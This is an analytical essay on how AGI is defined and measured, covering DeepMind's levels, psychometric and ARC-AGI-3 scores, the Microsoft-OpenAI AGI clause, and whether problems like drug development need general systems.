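Boris Kriuk's *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, published independently in May 2026, redefines "narrow" rather than defining "general". Kriuk points out that the usual meaning of "narrow", confined to one task or domain, fits modern language models badly, because saying they "only do language" treats language as a single domain and makes the idea of a domain meaningless. He proposes that a system is narrow if a person has to change its behavior when circumstances change, and that it becomes less narrow as it needs less of this help.

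By this standard, most large language models are narrow despite their breadth. If a shop changes its returns policy, somebody has to rewrite the instructions for its customer-service chatbot, even though the underlying model can discuss Kant and write software. But a program that solves only one family of equations is hardly narrow if it chooses all its own settings. Kriuk accepts this consequence and treats adaptivity and generality as separate properties.

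He also offers a rough measure, the adaptivity index:

α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the average number of settings a person has to choose before the system can handle a new task, and h_max is the number for a specialised system that experts tune by hand. The last term, ρ, is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialised system's. If experts normally choose 50 settings and a new system needs 5 while performing 90% as well, its index is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A system that needs no settings but performs half as well gets 0.5.

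It is not obvious how to count a chatbot's settings. Kriuk treats the wording of a prompt as something the user has to tune, but a one-line instruction and a ten-page one could each count as a single setting or as dozens. Needing an instruction is also not always a sign of narrowness. A shop assistant usually learns about a new returns policy from a manager, who is also acting from outside, and nobody concludes that the assistant has a narrow mind. The amount of work the outsider has to do matters more. The shop assistant needs a short memo, while an older machine-learning system might need new data and weeks of an engineer's time.

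Kriuk has identified a useful property, but it is closer to adaptability and autonomy than to what most people mean by narrowness. It also depends on more than the model. If the shop connects its chatbot to the policy database and has it check for changes every morning, nobody needs to rewrite the instructions any more. The system then becomes less narrow in Kriuk's sense without learning any new kind of task.

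## How broad are today's strongest systems?

Most definitions of AGI set a single threshold. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, instead proposed a scale with five levels of performance above "No AI", applied separately to narrow and general systems. It rated early chatbots as "emerging AGI".

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
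|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, a website where companies pay people to do small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a 1971 program that moved simulated toy blocks on command | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
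| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The ratings date from 2023, although a later revision renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". From Level 2 up, the comparison is only with adults who have the relevant skill. A program that translates Finnish as well as the median Finnish translator is therefore at the 50th percentile, even though it translates Finnish better than nearly everyone in the world.

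Morris and colleagues do not always follow this rule themselves. It requires comparing an image generator with people who draw well, but they rate OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. They add that a rating describes what a system can do, which may be more than its users get out of it. Many people found it hard to write good prompts for DALL-E 2, so in practice it may have performed only at the Competent level.

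A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, the leading chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were still at the Emerging level in mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall.

### What the grid leaves open

Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks that a general system must perform, and they are vague about how many it must pass. They write in one place that it must reach a given level on "most" cognitive tasks, and in another that the required share will be very high, though probably below 100%. A system that matches the median skilled adult on 70 out of 100 tasks would be a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but only an Emerging one if the threshold is 90%.

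Morris and colleagues also leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory, such as learning a new skill, and whether the people a system is compared with may use tools. An accountant is much harder to beat with a spreadsheet than without one. Showing that a system falls short of a level is easier than showing that it reaches it, because a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't. They therefore want a test to which people can keep adding new tasks.

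Even without a test, the grid helps to compare rival definitions. Morris and colleagues match Shanahan's definition to Competent AGI and the one in OpenAI's charter to Exceptional AGI, two levels higher. In 2023, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models were already AGI because they could handle so many topics, languages and kinds of task. Morris and colleagues place that definition at the Emerging level. They agree that breadth is essential but think a model that is unreliable at coding or mathematics is not yet broad enough.

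The DeepMind grid is less helpful on breadth because it has only two columns. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel argue instead that generality is a matter of degree, and they divide it into five levels, from single-task systems to systems as versatile as people. A hospital program that reads X-rays, drafts letters and books appointments fits neither DeepMind column well, but it could sit at one of the middle levels of this scale. Having more levels does not, however, make it easier to count the tasks a system can do.

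### A test borrowed from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems on tasks taken from tests of human intelligence. The marks are divided equally among ten broad abilities derived from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human cognition, which psychologists developed by giving people many different mental tests and working out which results tend to rise and fall together.

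| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping track of a list of digits as it changes | 2 | 4 |
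| Long-term memory storage | Retaining a new procedure and using it later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without making any up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Both models are now old, so these scores are mainly useful for showing how the test works. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. Developers normally fix a model's parameters when training ends, so conversations do not change them. Unless other software saves what the user said, the model has no record of it in the next conversation.

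The score does not measure the share of human jobs that a model can do, and it leaves out physical abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer it as a direct predictor of automation. Their test is a list of well-defined tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can test a system by hand with new examples. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the exact questions, but two examiners could reach different scores by choosing easier or harder examples.

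Weighting the ten abilities equally has some odd effects. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) includes a breakdown of the marks, in which planning a sequence of actions is worth one point in a hundred, the same as keeping a musical beat. Of the ten marks for speed, GPT-5 got the three for reading, writing and arithmetic, and none of the seven for skills such as reacting to a signal and moving a pointer. Slow reactions matter a great deal in a system that drives a car and hardly at all in one that drafts contracts, but both systems lose the same number of points for them.

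### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

Fares Fourati objects to adding up the scores. As percentages, GPT-5's scores on the ten abilities are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their ordinary average is 57, which hides the zero for long-term memory storage. An alternative is the geometric mean, for which we multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root. GPT-5's geometric mean is 0 because one of its scores is zero.

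Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another, and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs memories that last. If so, excellent algebra cannot make up for an inability to remember anything new. The geometric mean reflects this idea but takes it to an extreme, because it would give GPT-5 the same score of 0 as a system that failed every test.

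His own measure is a compromise that uses a whole family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The s values are the n scores, and p controls how far a strong score can offset a weak one. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. Suppose one system scores 50 on each of two abilities, while another scores 90 and 10. The first gets 50 at every p. The second gets 50 when p is 1, 40 when p is 0.5, 30 when p is 0, and 18 when p is −1. Fourati averages the result over every p from −1 to 1, which gives the balanced system 50 and the uneven one about 31.5.

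By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. That is still more than a threefold improvement, but it leaves GPT-5 much further from the 100% that stands for AGI than the ordinary average does. Improving a system's weakest ability also counts for more. If GPT-5's long-term memory score rose from 0 to 30 and nothing else changed, its ordinary average would rise by only three points, to 60, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54.

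However, the figure of 24% depends on an arbitrary choice. A single score of zero would make the geometric mean 0, so Fourati replaces zeros with one-millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 in his table. Replacing them with 1% would raise the mean to about 39, even though the model's memory would be no better. The final score would change too, so it is not much use as an exact measure of distance from AGI.

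Fourati cites two outside tests in support. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%, which is closer to the model's 24% than to its ordinary average. GPT-4 scored 6% on a hard reasoning test, close to its 7%. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities, and two such numbers can easily be close by chance.

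People with very uneven abilities are a better check. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, would have scored zero for visual and auditory processing, but she wrote books and gave lectures, and nobody would call her intelligence narrow. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could not form lasting new memories of facts and events. He scored above average on an intelligence test but needed care for the rest of his life. So a person or an AI system could have general intelligence despite a zero in one ability, but be unable to do most jobs because of it. Whether a zero should rule out AGI depends on whether AGI is defined by thinking or by independent work.

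Fourati also applied his measure to 17 existing AI tests, and some results show that models from late 2025 performed unevenly within a single subject. GPT-5.1 scored 94% on a well-known school mathematics competition and 1% on a collection of harder contest problems. A single mathematics score would hide that difference, just as an average over ten abilities hides a lack of memory.

### Unfamiliar games

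The ARC-AGI tests are meant to separate what a model can work out for itself from what it learned in training. They follow François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Chollet designed the original test, and the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs the series. In the first two versions, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) released in March, uses games instead.

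The games are abstract and turn-based, and players get no instructions. A player has to press buttons to find out what they do, infer the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to reach it. The games do not require knowledge of any language or culture. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A system's score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people, so pressing buttons at random until something works earns a very low score.

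At the launch, ARC Prize reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the best AI. The human figure means that people can solve every game, but an average person would score much lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

Scores rose quickly after that. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at several settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

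| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember during a game. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model can keep notes from one request to the next but loses its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter lets a model use memory features its developer designed. For Astra, this means keeping its private reasoning between requests and replacing old parts of a long record with a summary.

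OpenAI's staff had already complained about this in July. They found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to reinterpret the game each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When they kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize answered that a standard setup without special features for any provider keeps comparisons fair.

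Both sides have a point. Comparing two companies' models requires identical conditions, but a customer choosing a product wants to know how well it works with its normal memory features, and it makes little sense to judge Astra with some of them switched off. Neither of OpenAI's settings contains any information about the games, so the 99.9% does not come from giving the model answers. It does, however, measure the model and its memory system together. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness too, and Astra fell well short of that.

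OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and many reports compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this comparison exaggerates the improvement, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large gain in about two months.

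Astra also learned efficiently by the test's own measure. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize's staff, who had expected that AI systems might eventually solve the games but would need much more exploration than people. The shorthand Astra invented for its notes may explain its efficiency. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules Astra had inferred and the moves it planned, fitting a whole situation into one line.

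Newer models have since reached the top of the scale. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with entries up to November 2026, GPT-6.2 scores 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. The table does not distinguish between the two harnesses, but its figure for GPT-6 is 99.95%, so the top scores probably come from runs that used the providers' own memory features. Under those conditions, ARC-AGI-3 no longer separates the strongest systems.

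ARC-AGI-3 still clearly separates the strongest systems from many others. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. A system can be very good at finding the rule in a set of examples and still fail when it has to produce the examples itself by exploring. Before ARC-AGI-3 introduced games, high scores on the earlier puzzles could have been mistaken for evidence of a more general ability to learn.

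The ranking of the top systems also depends on the tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon beats Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable is ahead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of knowledge, reasoning and practical work.

ARC Prize warns against reading too much into a perfect score. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, whereas a new employee often has to cope with vague instructions, changing rules and colleagues who disagree about the goal. The games also test whether a system can learn during one attempt, not whether it retains what it learned over the following weeks, which is closer to what GPT-5 could not do on the psychological test. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence of fast learning in a new setting, which makes it harder to argue that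 the best models only repeat their training data. They are much weaker evidence about the full range of human tasks.

### Has AGI arrived?

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the physicist who coined the term and Nvidia's chief executive had both recently said the same. The physicist is presumably Mark Gubrud, whose 1997 definition requires AGI to be able to do practically any industrial or military job. It is hard to see how the models of early 2026 could have met that definition. At the time, Chollet said even the top models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, his new set of games.

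ARC Prize, Chollet's foundation, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Even after Astra's much better results, the foundation's staff call it "meaningful progress towards generalization" but do not claim that it is AGI. They did not raise the standard in response to Astra, since they had said when ARC-AGI-3 launched that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test can therefore show that a system falls short of AGI, but not that it has reached it.

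Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims about AI who coauthored with Hendrycks, gives reliability more weight in his own definition. He requires flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a person's. His suggested tests include understanding a film, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Cooking requires a robot, so even a perfect language model would fail that test. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, think physical skill adds to a system's generality but isn't required for AGI.

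Deciding whether a system meets the definition of general AI in OpenAI's charter requires evidence about how well it does economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the scores leave open whether Astra meets this economic standard, and that OpenAI reported no result for it on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks. Even a high GDPval score would cover only part of the definition, which also requires a high degree of autonomy.

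The strongest current systems clearly belong in the "general" column of the DeepMind grid, and the 2023 label "emerging" now looks too low for much of what they do. Calling them Competent AGI is harder to justify, because it requires showing that they match the median skilled adult on nearly all cognitive tasks. ARC-AGI-3 does not make that comparison, since its human baseline comes from members of the public playing games that were new to them, not from skilled lawyers, nurses or engineers doing their own jobs.

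### A contract that depended on the answer

The question also had legal consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors. Under the terms they announced in October 2025, if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI and an independent panel of experts confirmed it, OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. Microsoft's cloud service would lose its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end, rather than lasting until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 whether or not the panel confirmed AGI.

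This gave the two companies opposite interests in the verdict, which is a good reason to have an outside panel. But the panel would also need a definition of AGI. It could have confirmed AGI on the day of the announcement using Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, but would have needed years of evidence about work using the charter's.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again in April 2026, which removed much of the pressure. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a total cap, however far its technology advances, so a declaration of AGI would no longer end them. Microsoft's licence is also no longer exclusive.

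## Why might large problems need a general system?

Microsoft and OpenAI bargained over AGI because both expected it to be worth a great deal. Part of that expectation rests on the argument that large problems need a general system. Curing diseases or limiting climate change draws on more fields than any person can master, and a specialised tool covers only a small part of the work.

Demis Hassabis built DeepMind around this idea. In an interview at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he recalls pitching puzzled investors in 2010 on a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He meant building AGI and then applying it mainly to the big questions of science and medicine. There were too many of these to tackle in one lifetime, so he decided to build a tool that would help the experts in every field. In a 2016 interview with the Guardian, he said cancer,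 climate change, energy, genomics, macroeconomics, financial systems and physics were becoming too complex for even the cleverest people to master.

When it announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, OpenAI (2019) wrote that AGI would master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert, and would see connections across disciplines that no human could. It wanted people and AGI to work together on climate change, affordable healthcare and personalised education. OpenAI also complained that building an AI system still took a lot of manual engineering for each task. A general system would save developers that work even if a set of narrow systems could solve all the same problems.

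Four months earlier, two of OpenAI's founders, Brockman and Sutskever, had imagined a network of computerised doctors in *The OpenAI Mission*. It would accumulate more clinical experience than any human could, make fewer mistakes and cost very little. This example supports scale more than generality, because most of the benefit comes from pooling experience within medicine, and a specialised medical system with enough patients might do that just as well.

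In Mint's October 2026 profile, *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, Hassabis still describes his aim in the same two steps. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) comes closer to OpenAI's version. In it, Hassabis says that the biggest advances of the next ten to twenty years will come from combining distant fields, and that AI will help by finding what they have in common.

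However, Hassabis thinks that a good deal of "everything else" could come before AGI. He told the Stanford audience that, ideally, researchers would have built AGI slowly in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. It might have arrived ten years later, but in the meantime they would have turned parts of the work into specialised systems for curing diseases.

### The argument in steps

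None of these people sets out the argument formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Some problems require more knowledge than one person can master.
2. A specialised tool solves only the part of a problem that its makers built it for.
3. Somebody therefore has to frame the problem, divide it into parts and combine the results, and this is the hard step.
4. A system competent in all the relevant fields could do that step.

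If all four claims are true, a general system would be sufficient for framing and combining. It does not follow that large problems need one, because something else, such as a team of people with good software, might do the job just as well.

### Developing a drug

Drug development is a good test because it is a large problem that involves many fields, and AI companies often mention it. Salkunrakentaja's *DeepMindin johtaja ennustaa* (2026), an article on a Finnish investment site, gives the usual rough figures. A new drug takes more than ten years and about $2.5 billion to develop, and regulators approve only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials.

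| Stage | Main question | What helps to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target, usually a protein | Would blocking or boosting it help patients? | Genetics, laboratory studies and clinical experience, all incomplete |
| Find the target's shape | Where could a molecule attach? | A structure predictor or laboratory imaging |
| Design a molecule | Will it attach firmly, reach the right tissue and do no serious harm? | Several specialised models, and chemists |
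| Test it in cells and animals | Does it behave as predicted? | Experiments |
| Run clinical trials | Is it safe and effective in people? | Patients' results over months or years |
| Apply for approval | Do the benefits justify the risks? | The regulator's judgement |

No one person has mastered everything needed to develop a drug. A project needs geneticists, chemists, toxicologists, doctors, statisticians and lawyers, and each would struggle to do another's job. But a company can handle a problem that is too big for one person, and companies have been bringing drugs to market for over a century.

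The evidence also supports the claim about specialised tools. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, can show where a molecule might attach to a protein, but not whether attaching one there would help a patient. Hassabis's criteria for problems that suit today's AI methods help explain why: a huge space of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator to learn from, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Protein structure prediction meets all three. An average protein could fold in roughly 10³⁰⁰ ways, scientists had already worked out about 150,000 structures, and the right fold is roughly the one with the least free energy.

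Choosing a target fits these conditions badly. There is no formula for how much a patient will benefit, and each reliable data point comes from a clinical trial that takes years.

A tool that solves only one part of a large problem can still make a large difference if the part is well chosen. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, describes scientists at DeepMind and elsewhere using AI on "root node" problems, bottlenecks whose solution opens up whole branches of research. Protein folding was one. Once a reliable protein structure is available, ordinary specialists can do much of the research that follows without a machine that understands the whole field.

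The failure of verubecestat, an Alzheimer's drug, suggests that framing the problem is often the hard step. Many researchers believed that amyloid-beta, a protein fragment that builds up in patients' brains, was driving the disease. Merck's chemists designed verubecestat to block an enzyme that helps produce it. The drug lowered amyloid-beta in patients' spinal fluid as intended, but in a trial of nearly 2,000 people it did not slow their decline. The mistake lay in the choice of target, or perhaps in treating patients too late, so a better-designed molecule would not have saved the project.

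Combining the parts is also hard, because improving one result can worsen another. Adding a group of atoms to a drug molecule may help it dissolve in the blood but stop it from attaching firmly to its target. Two models may each predict one of these properties well, but their predictions alone don't determine how much of one to give up for the other. The right trade-off depends on the dose, how ill the patients are, and whether they can take a tablet or need an injection.

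Hassabis agrees about framing, and says that asking the right question is the hardest part of science. But in early 2026 he said that AI systems could not yet do this, and he expected conjectures to come from human experts for the next decade or so. Part of his evidence was that language models could not learn a new game, but within months the best models were beating most people at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Learning a game with a fixed goal is still very different from deciding which protein is worth ten years of work.

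The remaining claim is that a system competent in all the relevant fields could frame the problem and combine the results. Broad knowledge would certainly help. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers turn white and painful in the cold, to unusually thick blood. A separate group reported that fish oil made blood thinner. Hardly anyone seems to have read both. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. This is the kind of connection OpenAI had in mind, and there are probably many more in the published literature. But Swanson was not a medical researcher, and he found this one with a database search and patient reading, so finding such connections does not always require superhuman expertise.

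A general system would not need to know every field in advance. Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that by "general" he means able to learn in any domain. In drug development, nobody can list beforehand everything a project will involve. A team may unexpectedly need to know how a tablet coating behaves in humid climates, which a fixed set of tools would not cover. A system that can learn the subject in an afternoon could continue the work.

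### Ten tools and a coordinator

Combining specialised tools can take a lot of work because each may need connections to many others. Suppose ten tools in a hypothetical project each have to exchange results with every other. Each has nine partners, and every connection joins two tools, so there are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 connections to build and maintain. If all ten exchange results only with a central coordinator, there are 10. With 20 tools the numbers are 190 and 20, so a coordinator saves more connections as the project grows.

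The illustration makes the problem look worse than it usually is. Drug development runs largely in sequence, and ten tools in a row need only nine connections. A coordinator also does not have to be intelligent. If the tools exchange data in a shared file format, a programmer has to write only one converter for each of the ten tools.

A shared format works as long as the results mean the same thing to everyone who uses them, but often they do not. AlphaFold marks some parts of a predicted structure as less reliable than others. If the drug should attach to an unreliable part, somebody has to realise that the next tool's high-confidence prediction about attachment is worth very little. A coordinator needs enough biology to see this, and enough chemistry, toxicology and statistics to catch similar problems elsewhere. It does not need to be a world expert in any of these fields, just as the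 manager of a drug project is seldom the company's best chemist.

The effort of combining specialised tools is a reason to want a general coordinator, but not to get rid of the tools. Without them, there would be nothing to coordinate, and the case for a general system would depend on whether it could do their jobs as well as they do. Before Google launched Gemini, Hassabis suggested that a central model could send each request to the right specialised tool, according to The Decoder. Users would feel that they were dealing with one large system while using many smaller ones.

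Demis Hassabis's drug company, Isomorphic Labs, is building a system that covers many diseases but serves one purpose, drug discovery. Semafor reports that the company aims to develop a technology for "hundreds of diseases" instead of any one drug. Hassabis told Mint that it is building "many models, and then a whole process" for drug discovery. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes the strategy as combining AI models with data generation, software and physical infrastructure.

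Moon (2026), in *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, reports that Google disbanded the team behind AlphaFold, a narrow system, in July 2026 to focus on Gemini, a general one. The decision shows that Google expects its researchers to be most useful working on Gemini, but it is not evidence that Gemini can predict the shape of a protein.

### AI-complete problems

Some AI researchers have suspected that people cannot divide certain large problems into pieces small enough for specialised tools. They call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it fully would require general intelligence, even if the problem looks narrow.

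Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" by analogy with NP-complete problems in computer science. One example of an NP-complete problem is timetabling exams so that no student has two at once. Anyone can quickly check a finished timetable, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every case. Mathematicians have proved that a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all the others, because each can be converted into any other. Erik Mueller made a similar claim about AI in his 1987 doctoral dissertation, writing that if we could solve one AI-complete problem, we could solve them all.

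In 2012, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a more exact definition, in which a problem is AI-complete if people can solve it and an efficient procedure can convert every other AI problem into it. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass as human in a written conversation, is a natural candidate. The examiner may ask about anything, so the test can include any puzzle that someone can write down.

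Translation was long a candidate for a problem that needs a general system, though the reason is less obvious. To translate "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big" into French, a translator has to choose a masculine pronoun for the trophy or a feminine one for the suitcase, and the grammar doesn't settle which is right. The translator has to know that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too big. If we change "big" to "small", the pronoun has to change too, because it now refers to the suitcase. Someone could write a similar sentence whose correct pronoun depended on a fact about chemistry or contract law, so a translator that never made a mistake would need to know nearly everything.

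But few sentences are that hard to translate. Translation is AI-complete only if it must be perfect, and most customers don't need that. A specialised translator that fails on one sentence in a hundred is still very useful for reading a foreign newspaper, although less so for a peace treaty.

Experience with other candidates for AI-completeness is mixed. Researchers once listed computer vision as AI-complete, but specialised programs that could do nothing else became very good at recognising objects in photographs. Language fits the idea better, since the models that finally handled it well were broad. This may be because language requires broad knowledge, or because developers trained the models on text about a very wide range of subjects. Mathematicians have proved that certain problems are NP-complete, but nobody has proved that a practical task such as driving or peer review is AI-complete,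 so calling it that is an informed guess about how hard it is.

Some parts of a large problem may be hard to handle with specialised tools. In a clinical trial, for example, someone has to record why patients drop out. A patient who writes "I couldn't face the stairs any more" might be describing a side effect, the disease itself or a broken lift. A simple classifier can handle common answers, but unusual ones need ordinary human understanding, and they can be important to the trial.

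### Organisations already combine specialists

People have long solved problems that none of them could solve alone. No engineer who worked on the Moon landings understood the whole spacecraft in detail. Brockman and Sutskever concede this when they write that we already live with entities that surpass individual human abilities, "which we call companies", and compare AGI to a "hyper-effective company". If a company can bring together all the necessary knowledge, the limits of a single human mind do not by themselves show that we need AGI.

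A defender of general systems can reply that companies combine knowledge slowly and lose some of it in the process. Specialists can only warn their colleagues about problems they recognise. Suppose a chemist alters a molecule to make it cheaper to manufacture, and the new version breaks down in sunlight. The packaging team, which has ordered clear glass vials, may not find out until the first batch spoils. A single system with information about both the chemistry and the packaging plan could detect the conflict at once.

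That is an advantage, but organisations also have one, because their members can disagree. A geneticist who thinks the target is wrong may say so even after the chemists have committed to it. If one system does all the framing and combining, a mistaken belief about genetics can affect every stage, and asking that system to check its work offers less protection than asking someone with a different background.

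Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold's predictions away also supports spreading work across many groups rather than relying on one. About three million researchers in 190 countries have used the predictions, including people working on neglected diseases and on crops. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that no single organisation could have done all that, and that DeepMind could have explored only a small part of what the structures made possible. Each researcher brought a problem that DeepMind's staff might never have thought of.

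The remaining argument for a general system is that it could work faster, cost less and find connections that would otherwise be missed. These may be excellent reasons to build one, and they are also reasons to give it to existing organisations, whose specialists can tell when it is wrong.

### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed AI services as another way to cover a wide range of tasks. He thought discussions of advanced AI paid too much attention to a single agent with goals of its own, when companies mostly want services. A service does a bounded task, such as translating a document, with limited time and resources, and then delivers the result.

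Drexler argues that, together, AI services could eventually cover any task that a general agent could, if they include the service of making new services. Developing an AI system consists of tasks such as gathering data, choosing a design and testing the result. As AI takes over more of these tasks, making a service for a new purpose becomes quick and cheap.

In drug development, one service might read the literature and propose ten targets with the evidence for each. Another could design molecules for the target the company picks, and a third could plan the trial. People would choose between the options. Framing the problem would then be one more service, and a human would make the final decision.

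One worry is that a set of narrow services may miss something valuable that none of them was assigned to find. Pfizer first tested sildenafil as a treatment for angina, a kind of chest pain. The results for angina were disappointing, but men in the early trials reported erections, and the company later sold the drug as Viagra. A service asked only to measure the effect on angina would have reported a failure and stopped. Drexler could answer that a sensible designer would also ask for side effects, since trials routinely record them. But somebody still had to recognize that the drug could be sold for its side effect, and it is hard to write a specification for noticing something no one expected.

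Drexler's proposal conflicts less with a general coordinator than it first appears, because he was mainly arguing against a unified agent. He accepted that a service might draw on wide knowledge of the world to do a bounded task, as a good translator must. A large language model that compares ten drug targets on request and then stops would count as a service in his sense, even though it can also explain tax forms. His objection applies to having the coordinator pursue the whole project by itself for years, which concerns autonomy more than generality.

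### Experiments, data and politics

Perhaps large problems stay unsolved for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. For example, a trial that follows patients for two years can't finish sooner, however clever its designers are.

Salkunrakentaja reports that Hassabis believes moving drug discovery from the laboratory into computer simulations could make it up to a thousand times more efficient. Suppose a drug takes ten years, with four in the laboratory and six in trials and approval. If AI made the laboratory work a thousand times faster, those four years would shrink to about a day and a half, but the drug would still take about six years. Isomorphic planned to start its first trials in 2025, then postponed them to the end of 2026. In October 2026, Exame still described clinical evaluation as the next step for Isomorphic's candidates.

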